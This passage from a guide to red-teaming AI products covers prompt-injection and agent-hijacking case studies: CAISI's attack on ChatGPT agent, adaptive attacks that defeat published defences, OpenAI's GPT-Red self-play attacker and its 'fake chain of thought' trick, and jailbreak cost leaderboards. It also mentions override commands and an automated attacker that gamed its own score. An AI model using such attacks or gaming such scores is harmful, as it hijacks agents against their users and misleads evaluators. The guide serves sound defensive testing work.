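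According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers first believed that the product's security measures made the flaws impossible to exploit. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account is the better source.) After further analysis, the testers found a way past those measures by adding agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an agent. The combined attack also got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT agent to help them find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

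OpenAI has not published the technical details, but the general idea is familiar in computer security. An attacker who can't reach a flaw directly may be able to trick a trusted program into reaching it. A success rate of 50% is more than enough for someone who can try again. Each step could still have been fairly reliable, since three steps that each worked 80% of the time would all work 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

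Software-security specialists could have found the two flaws, but they might well have reported them as minor because the product's protections stood in the way. Machine-learning specialists could have hijacked the agent without knowing that the flaws would then let them take control of a computer. The attack required someone to see that hijacking the agent would make the flaws exploitable. CAISI employs scientists with expertise in both fields, and OpenAI credits that mix for the result. A developer that hires one firm to test the software and another to test the model should therefore have them share notes while both are still working. If it waits for their final reports, it may receive a list of minor findings that nobody has tried to combine.

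Ordinary web flaws can also let an attacker create an AI agent. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw That Could Let Attackers Forge an AI* describes a flaw that the security firm Zenity Labs found in the tool businesses use to build ChatGPT agents. The flaw was a form of cross-site request forgery, which web developers have known about for decades, in which an attacker causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. An employee who fell for a single phishing message could have launched an invisible agent inside the company, under the attacker's remote control.

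### Proving the harm and recording it

Testers prove an attack by causing the damage they defined in advance, on the complete product, without affecting real data or systems. For the office assistant, this means getting the fake customer list sent to an outside test address. A working demonstration is worth the extra effort because engineers can easily dismiss a theoretical flaw, as CAISI's testers at first did with their own findings. An insider can help by planting realistic data and checking that an apparent success isn't caused by the test environment.

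Some harms are harder to demonstrate. Microsoft's team tested whether criminals could automate telephone scams with a leading language model. The testers used a jailbreak to make the model accept the task, described persuasion techniques to it and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech tools. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The test showed that a scammer could build such a system from readily available parts, but it didn't measure how many people would fall for the scam.

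To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. One picture of a male boss does not prove bias, so the team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models could reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but the team sometimes needed specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons.

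Testers should record an attack in enough detail that somebody who wasn't there can repeat it. The record should include the exact inputs in order, the date, the product version, the settings, the account type, the active safeguards and any special access the testers used. Because a model's output varies, it should also include the number of attempts and how many succeeded. Otherwise an engineer who tries the attack once and sees it fail may close the report. Testers should record failed ideas too, so that the next team doesn't repeat them unknowingly and can retry them after an update.

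At this stage, the insider contributes the server log, which records what the system did, and a saved copy of the version under test. Without that copy, an overnight update could make the attack impossible to reproduce. Both sides should handle the finished record like any other dangerous material from the test.

### Attacks built for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises to beat a specific defence. Babo's e-mail to ChatGPT was adaptive because he designed it with OpenAI's earlier fix in mind. The alternative is to replay a fixed collection of old attacks, which takes little effort but mainly shows whether the defender has seen them before.

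CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments where an agent does office work and comes across malicious instructions. The model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did, and the strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks specifically for this model, and tested them on the remaining tasks, where the best attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which they weren't designed for. The model is now old, but the experiment shows that a model's resistance to known attacks may reveal little about its resistance to new ones.

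In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four methods: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a contest with over 500 human participants. In each method, the attacker repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results, and uses the most promising ones to produce better attacks.

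In the automated adaptive search, one language model rewrote promising attacks while another rated the results from 1 to 10. The search could query its target up to 800 times in each scenario. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate of a standard attack template from AgentDojo, followed by that of the search.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
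| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PromptGuard | A separate filter looks for attacks in the text | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter, trained to raise fewer false alarms | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |

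The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model was safe and that every defence was perfect. The adaptive search succeeded in at least 47% of cases. Some defences may still have helped, since the search did worse against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting than without it. But results varied a lot between runs, so a difference of that size needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

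Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the outside text as the cause and raises an alarm. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about its design. When Nasr and colleagues included the full design, the search soon found attacks that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%. The increase supports Kerckhoffs's advice not to rely on an attacker's ignorance.

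The study doesn't prove that every defence will fail. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent commits to its plan before reading any outside text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Those systems can handle fewer kinds of task as a result of this protection. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which many criminals lack. The study casts most doubt on how the 12 defences had been tested. Nasr and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed set of attacks won't make a model robust, and that developers need to generate new attacks against the model as it trains.

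### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team, trained by reinforcement learning, that attacked the company's browser agent. In July 2026 it announced a much more ambitious attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that it learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models practise against one another and improve together. A round of training goes roughly as follows:

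1. A defender receives an ordinary task, such as finding a document and summarising it. The attacker may change one thing the defender will read, such as the body of an e-mail.
2. The attacker receives a harmful goal, such as making the defender send simulated private data to an outside address. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text of the e-mail.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises the draft. It can do this a limited number of times.
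4. The attacker submits a final version. Automated checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by being too long, and the attacker then earns nothing.
5. The defender reads the final version and continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that they become more likely to repeat what earned a reward.

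The defender needs a reward for finishing its task, because otherwise it could win by refusing to read any e-mail. The attacker should be able to change only what a real stranger could. For example, it may write an e-mail but not alter the program that delivers it.

As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate dropped until the attacker found another. Early in training it mostly used commands to ignore previous instructions, and more elaborate attacks appeared later. When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. With several defenders, it had to find the particular weaknesses of each. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed on the others.

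OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main products. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Other researchers had already published work on self-play red teaming at a smaller scale, and Wallace and colleagues present the scale and variety of tasks as their main advance.

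OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test based on a 2025 contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. In ten data-theft tests against a coding agent, GPT-Red did about as well as an ordinary GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks but kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 stalled.

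The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test. OpenAI says the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack comes in the user's own message. When GPT-Red attacked it in the scenarios from the contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. But on groups of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. A customer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well GPT-5.6 handles unfamiliar attacks. All these figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the tests to confirm them because the company is keeping GPT-Red to itself, which is a reasonable precaution with a model trained to hijack other models.

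OpenAI also claimed that GPT-Red had discovered a new type of attack, the "fake chain of thought". The attacker writes text that resembles the target model's own notes, and the target treats the false conclusions as its own. After MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* appeared, researchers with no connection to OpenAI told the magazine that they had developed a very similar attack at around the same time. Their attack was part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first wrote about theirs, and it added an acknowledgement of the concurrent work to its paper.

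Outsiders cannot easily tell who found the trick first, and the order matters less to a defender than the coincidence. If an automated attacker and a separate group of people found the same trick within a short time, criminals could probably find it too. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that self-play was a good approach and that the results looked "very promising".

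### What people and machines each do better

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of human and automated attacks seem to contradict each other. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. A year later, OpenAI reported that its automated system had outperformed people by 84% to 13%.

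Part of the explanation is that GPT-Red was a stronger attacker. OpenAI trained it for the job at great expense, while Nasr and colleagues used a general-purpose model to write attacks. The way successes were counted probably matters too. Nasr and colleagues counted a human success if any participant succeeded, and they often compared hundreds of participants with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of average success rates, which suggests that the 13% reflects a typical human attack and not the best that the whole group could do.

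The best attacks can succeed even when nearly all others fail. No more than 2.4% of the attacks submitted against MELON worked on any of the six models in that part of the contest, but participants still produced 69 successful ones. A developer has to worry about those 69 because other people can copy them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. In later tests, attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. Testers with several models to attack should therefore start with the most robust.

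Machines can keep trying for longer than people can. GPT-Red can test small variations of an attack for as long as it has computing power, and OpenAI's researchers say it is much better than a person at finding which version works. A machine can also repeat the whole set of attacks after every update and produce enough examples to train a defender. Microsoft built PyRIT for similar reasons. This free tool generates variations, runs known types of attack and scores the answers, so the company's testers can cover many more possibilities than they could by hand.

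People are still better at deciding what to attack. GPT-Red works within a scenario it is given, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a person may think of a scenario or a class of attack that GPT-Red would never try. In CAISI's test of ChatGPT agent, a person had to suspect that two apparently useless software flaws were worth re-examining. GPT-Red has also had less training in jailbreaks, image-based attacks and attacks that develop over a long conversation. The last gap matters because a patient attacker rarely asks for everything in the first message. These are limits of the current version, and OpenAI plans to work on them, so they may not last.

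People also have to check whether an automated attacker has really succeeded. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model had to make its target print a certain phrase. It learned that repeating any phrase many times made the target likely to copy it, which earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that people must also judge how an answer would affect someone in distress, or whether it would cause offence in a culture the model's developers don't know well.

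OpenAI combines human and automated testing by giving GPT-Red an attack a person has discovered and asking it to find all the variations. The office assistant's developer could do the same with a cheaper automated attacker. During the day, the testers would look for new routes into the assistant, such as text in a picture or a calendar invitation. Overnight, the automated attacker would try thousands of wordings on each route inside a sealed copy of the product. The next morning, the testers would discard the false successes and check whether any real ones could be combined with software flaws they already knew about.

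## Measuring what was found and estimating what was missed

Suppose the internal team and the specialist firm find 44 flaws in the office assistant. The developer can't tell from that number alone whether the product is weak or the testers were persistent. If two people found all 44 in a five-day week, each flaw took less than a quarter of a tester-day, and another week would probably turn up many more. If ten people needed 12 weeks, each flaw took nearly 14 tester-days (600 ÷ 44), and the product is much harder to break. Testers should therefore record their hours, attempts and computing costs alongside the flaws.

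The count also depends on what testers treat as one flaw. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks against a small model and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11. The test was small, and the researchers had picked tasks with known weaknesses, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of their four setups.

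They blame this partly on repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, it tended to reuse that trick in new words. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

For the office assistant, a sensible rule is to count two attacks as one flaw if the same repair would stop both. Under this rule, a thousand wordings of an instruction hidden in an attachment count once, and an instruction in a calendar invitation counts separately. The rule is imperfect because engineers may not know what a repair will stop until they have built it.

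### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work, or the share of targets that fail within a set number of attempts. The choice of measure can make a large difference. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a firm that also runs red-teaming contests, counts 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The second figure is more useful to a developer that wants to know how many determined attackers will get through.

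A single rate can also hide large differences between kinds of attack. In a 2025 contest covered by The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, attacks hidden in outside content worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. At those rates, a team that made 90% of its attempts directly would report an overall rate of about 8%, while a team that made only 10% directly would report about 25%. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco and found that the models ranked differently on single prompts than on attacks spread over several turns. Cisco sells security products and has some interest in finding ordinary tests inadequate, but a customer whose staff hold long conversations with an assistant would still want both results.

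The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In the contest where over 400 people tried to hijack 13 models, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user, according to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*. By that definition, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The figure leaves out attacks that did the harm but failed to hide it. The office assistant's developer should record those as well, since an employee who notices a theft a minute later can't get the customer list back.

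Automated scoring introduces its own errors. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), compared an automated scorer with human judgements of 600 answers. The scorer missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If only 5 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, it would catch about 4 of them but also flag about 23 failures (995 × 0.023), so most of the reported successes would be false. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged answers, and preferably a sample of the others. People make mistakes too. FAR.AI's reviewers rechecked 84 answers on which the scorer and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the scorer on 18.

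### Repeated attempts

The stranger who wants the customer list can write to the same employee more than once. If each e-mail has a chance *p* of working, it has a chance 1 − *p* of failing. If the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A flaw that gives each e-mail a 2% chance of success can seem minor after one try, but a stranger who sends 15 e-mails has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 0.26).

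Real attempts are rarely independent, as tests of Anthropic's models show. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for its successors come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success in several attempts | What independence would predict |
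|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The formula predicts too much every time, and by far the most at 100 attempts. The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the stranger has a 20% chance per e-mail against one assistant in ten, perhaps because of how those employees have set theirs up, and no chance against the rest. The average is still 2% per e-mail. But after 15 e-mails he has succeeded against only

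0.1 × (1 − 0.8^15) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10% of the assistants, and further e-mails will hardly help. Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, which studies how the chance of a success grows as an attacker draws more answers from a model, also treats slow growth as the baseline.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It treats every e-mail as equally likely to succeed, but an attacker who learns from failure may discover after ten e-mails that the filter ignores pictures and succeed with the eleventh. Measuring success over repeated attempts directly is therefore better. The office assistant's testers could set up 50 realistic mailboxes, allow 15 attempts on each and count how many leak the list. They should take the number of attempts from the threat model, because 15 e-mails to one employee might pass unnoticed, while 10,000 would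 probably set off an alarm.

Not all developers publish such figures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares 2026 safety documents and finds that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. As the table shows, a customer can't reliably work out one kind of figure from the other.

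### When every attempt fails

Suppose the specialist firm sends the assistant 300 e-mails with hidden instructions and none of them works. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be small enough for 300 tries to miss. Statisticians deal with this by asking how high the rate could be before a result this clean became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of *p* for which

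(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.01. The firm can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 1% per try. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failed tries (3 ÷ 300 = 1%).

A success rate of 1% per attempt would still be a serious problem. An attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance, the firm would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row. An automated attacker can make that many attempts overnight, but a person would need about a month.

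The bound covers only the kinds of attack in the test. If all 300 e-mails carried their instructions in the message text, it doesn't apply to instructions in pictures or calendar invitations. The bound also assumes that the tries are independent. If the 300 e-mails were really 60 wordings each of 5 ideas, and the wording made no difference, the firm made only 5 independent tries, and the upper bound would be about 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The right bound probably lies between that figure and the one for 300 independent tries, since wording usually makes some difference.

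A scorer that misses successful attacks weakens the bound further. If the firm's scorer missed 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's did, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.3% (1% ÷ 0.764). This increase is small compared with the effect of trying only five ideas.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Two teams of testers can estimate how many flaws they both missed by using a method from biology called capture-recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

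Suppose the 44 flaws in the office assistant consist of 30 that the insiders found and 20 that the outsiders found, with 6 on both lists (30 + 20 − 6 = 44). The outsiders found 6 of the insiders' 30 flaws, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all the flaws, their 20 imply a total of 100. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100.

The developer would know about 44 flaws, and 56 would still be waiting for somebody to find them.

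With an overlap this small, the estimate is very rough. Four shared flaws would have given an estimate of 150, and nine would have given 67. A common correction for small samples, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, gives 92, with a 95% range of roughly 46 to 138. So the developer may have found nearly all the flaws or only a third of them. If the teams share no flaws, the basic formula divides by zero, and the only safe conclusion is that many flaws probably remain.

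The method also makes assumptions that red teams often break. The product must stay the same while both teams test it. If an engineer repairs ten of the insiders' flaws before the outsiders start, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, even though the product now has fewer flaws. The teams must also agree on what counts as the same flaw. Matching attacks by exact wording leaves almost no overlap and makes the estimate enormous, while matching them by broad type, such as "prompt injection", makes nearly all of them overlap and gives an estimate little higher than the number already known.

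The hardest assumption to meet is that a flaw one team finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second team's search. Some flaws are simply easier to find. Suppose the assistant has 200 flaws, of which 20 are so obvious that each team has a 90% chance of finding each one, and 180 are so obscure that the chance is only 5%. On average, each team will find 18 obvious flaws and 9 obscure ones, 27 in all. They will share about 16 of the obvious ones and almost none of the others. The formula then gives

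27 × 27 ÷ 16.65 ≈ 44,

less than a quarter of the true number. Two teams that think alike cause the same error, because they look in the same places and overlook the same things. A large overlap can therefore mean either that few flaws remain or that both teams missed the same ones.

Automated attackers are especially likely to search in similar ways. PISmith and RL-Hammer both largely stopped trying new approaches early in their training, according to Help Net Security. Timm and colleagues compared jailbreaks assembled at random with ones an expert assembled from the same parts. The expert's worked much more often, but the two methods succeeded against the same models in the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean exactly the same order). A developer that treated these as two independent searches would find plenty of overlap and wrongly conclude that little remained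 to be found.

Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If insiders search the code and outsiders attack the model, they may find few of the same flaws because neither team could have found most of what the other did, and the estimate will be too high. The comparisons of methods in ordinary software have this problem. For the office assistant, the developer should apply the formula only to the attack through a stranger's e-mail, which both teams tested separately, and treat the estimate as a lower limit if the teams have similar backgrounds. An estimate of 100 would be a much stronger reason to pay for another search than an estimate of 46 would be to stop.

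### The price of a jailbreak

Teams can also measure a safeguard by how much time or money it takes to defeat. In a talk that FAR.AI published as *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI reported that his team could jailbreak every frontier model it tested, but the time needed varied widely. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. Reporting only a 100% success rate in both cases would have hidden that improvement. The time also depends on the attackers' skill, however, and few teams are as skilled as UK AISI's.

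FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500. They ran all 1,500 against four leading models, using harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

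Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests in each of the five domains, and kept testing it in a domain if it worked on at least 4. The attack then had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests in that domain. If it did, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%). A jailbreak that worked on only a third of the requests wouldn't count, even if those were the most dangerous ones.

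| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert red teamer's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. The red teamer had not tailored them to any particular model, so an expert who did would probably find more.

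The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They are a poor guide to what one attacker would pay, because he needs only one jailbreak and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests each candidate on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. With a correction for near-duplicates, the estimated cost is between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The exact costs depend on the modelling assumptions, but the order of the models stayed the same whenever the researchers varied those assumptions.

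In this calculation, no universal jailbreak for biology was found for either model, so the cost of one is also "more than $14,200". FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack on Grok that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop. The full study doesn't support that claim, because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes in just one domain.

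The $14,200 is a 95% bound, like the one for 300 failed e-mails. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. The sum is also small enough for a criminal gang to afford easily, and it would be negligible to a government.

FAR.AI counted only the cost of the queries, at the companies' published rates. An attacker would also have to build the tools and pay any helpers. On the other hand, Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's head, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The researchers also tested the models through plain chat, without tools, and didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The results describe the models as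 they were during two weeks in June and July 2026.

FAR.AI lists Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and UK AISI as funders in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. None of them sells an AI model. But FAR.AI had worked on the safeguards of OpenAI, one of the companies it later ranked, as an outside red team for ChatGPT agent. This connection is relevant to the ranking but doesn't make it wrong, and FAR.AI has published its method in unusual detail.

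### Success within 15 attacks

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks covering misuse, safeguard strength and agent behaviour. Its researchers write the tests, take attacks from its public contests and keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The prompt-injection benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica, a news site drawing on a report by TechCrunch, lists the lowest rates as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model anyone can download.

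Even 2.3% would worry a large customer. If the office assistant resisted attacks as well as the best model, the stranger could expect to get into 115 mailboxes by sending 15 e-mails to each of the 5,000 employees. The real number could be much lower or higher, depending on the product's own filter and permissions.

Good results on one kind of attack don't guarantee good results on another. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to Anthropic figures quoted by Schneier on Security, the model's failure rate on prompt injection was 20.0% within 15 attempts, ten times that of Claude Opus 5. For a company choosing a model, the prompt injection result matters more if the model will power an assistant that reads strangers' mail, while the jailbreak result matters more for a public chatbot with no tools.

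The number of attempts also matters when comparing results. Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological safeguard results as the chance of a break in one attempt, which was 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those figures aren't comparable with the 15-attack results, and the tracker also showed that such safeguards weaken under sustained attack.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has business interests in the field it judges. It developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, and Anthropic uses a test from Gray Swan and UK AISI in its safety documents. Several AI developers also worked with Gray Swan on the paper about its hijacking contest, according to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to. Nvidia's last place suggests that the partnership didn't get it a favorable score. Keeping test items private makes cheating harder,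 but it also means outsiders must take much of the scoring on trust.

### Ranking flaws by severity

A developer can't repair 44 flaws on the same day. Success rates help it decide which to repair first, but they measure only how likely an attack is to work. The security company Snyk, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, calls them an "empirical stand-in for likelihood". To rank a flaw, the developer also needs to judge how much harm it could do, what access an attacker would need and whether anyone would notice the attack in time.

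Harm depends on how many people an attack affects and whether the company can undo the damage. The company can cancel an order for the wrong printer, but it can't undo a leak once employees have seen each other's salaries. Ease depends on the skill and money an attack takes and how often it succeeds. Access matters because far more people can exploit a flaw that requires only an e-mail address than one that requires an employee's account.

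Detection can change the result more than any of these. If the stranger's e-mail works 2% of the time and he writes to all 5,000 employees, he will get into 100 mailboxes on average. If the security staff notice the attack and block him after 50 e-mails, the average falls to one. He still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting into at least one mailbox before he is blocked, so detection limits this attack but doesn't prevent it. An alarm after the theft helps much less against an attack that needs only one success, such as stealing the whole payroll.

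Four of the office assistant's flaws might compare as follows. The ratings are judgements, and another developer could reasonably disagree with one or two.

| Flaw | Harm | Ease | Access needed | Chance of detection | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an attached picture makes the assistant forward mail | Loss of private mail, possibly from many employees | Works on 2% of e-mails and costs almost nothing | An employee's e-mail address | Low, because the employee sees a normal summary | Critical |
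| A shared document makes a colleague's assistant reveal the payroll file | Everyone's salary | Works on 5% of assistants | An employee's account and a shared folder | Moderate, because the document carries its author's name | High |
| A jailbreak produces convincing scam letters | Small, since other tools can write them too | Takes a skilled user several hours | A paid account | High, because the attempts trigger flags and a ban | Medium |
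| The assistant reveals the names of its internal tools | None on its own | Works almost every time | Any account | Low | Low |

Some companies score each flaw's harm and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. This is quick, but it can give very different flaws the same score. A flaw with harm 5 and likelihood 1 ties with one that has harm 1 and likelihood 5, so a small chance of real help with a biological weapon could rank the same as a chatbot that is often rude. A developer that uses scores should have a person review every flaw in the highest harm category, however unlikely it seems.

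Two people should rate each flaw separately and discuss any large difference, because the engineer who built a feature may be too lenient and the tester who broke it may overrate the flaw out of pride. They should also rate combinations of flaws, since a second flaw can make the tool names dangerous, as in Microsoft's test.

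## Repairing, retesting and disclosing flaws

The office assistant's most urgent flaw lets an attacker use a picture to make it forward an employee's mail, which works on 2% of tries. The specialist firm has reported the attack, and the developer now has to reproduce it, find the cause, choose a repair and check that it works.

### Sorting and reproducing reports

Before a reported flaw is repaired, someone has to triage it, which means checking whether it is already known, deciding how urgent it is and passing it to the right engineer. Triage becomes harder as reports multiply. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bug bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A report is much quicker to check if it includes a working demonstration. *OpenAI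 raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

At a 2% success rate, an engineer who sends the firm's picture to the assistant ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing the attack work (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). He needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. He should run them on the saved copy of the version that the firm attacked and then on the current version, because an unrelated update may have hidden the flaw without removing it.

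Some developers avoid this work by accepting only reliable attacks. OpenAI's bounty for safety flaws covers agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The picture attack would fall far short of that rate, although it could open 100 mailboxes in a company with 5,000 employees. A developer that adopts such a rule should make an exception for attacks that take almost no effort to repeat.

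### From symptom to cause

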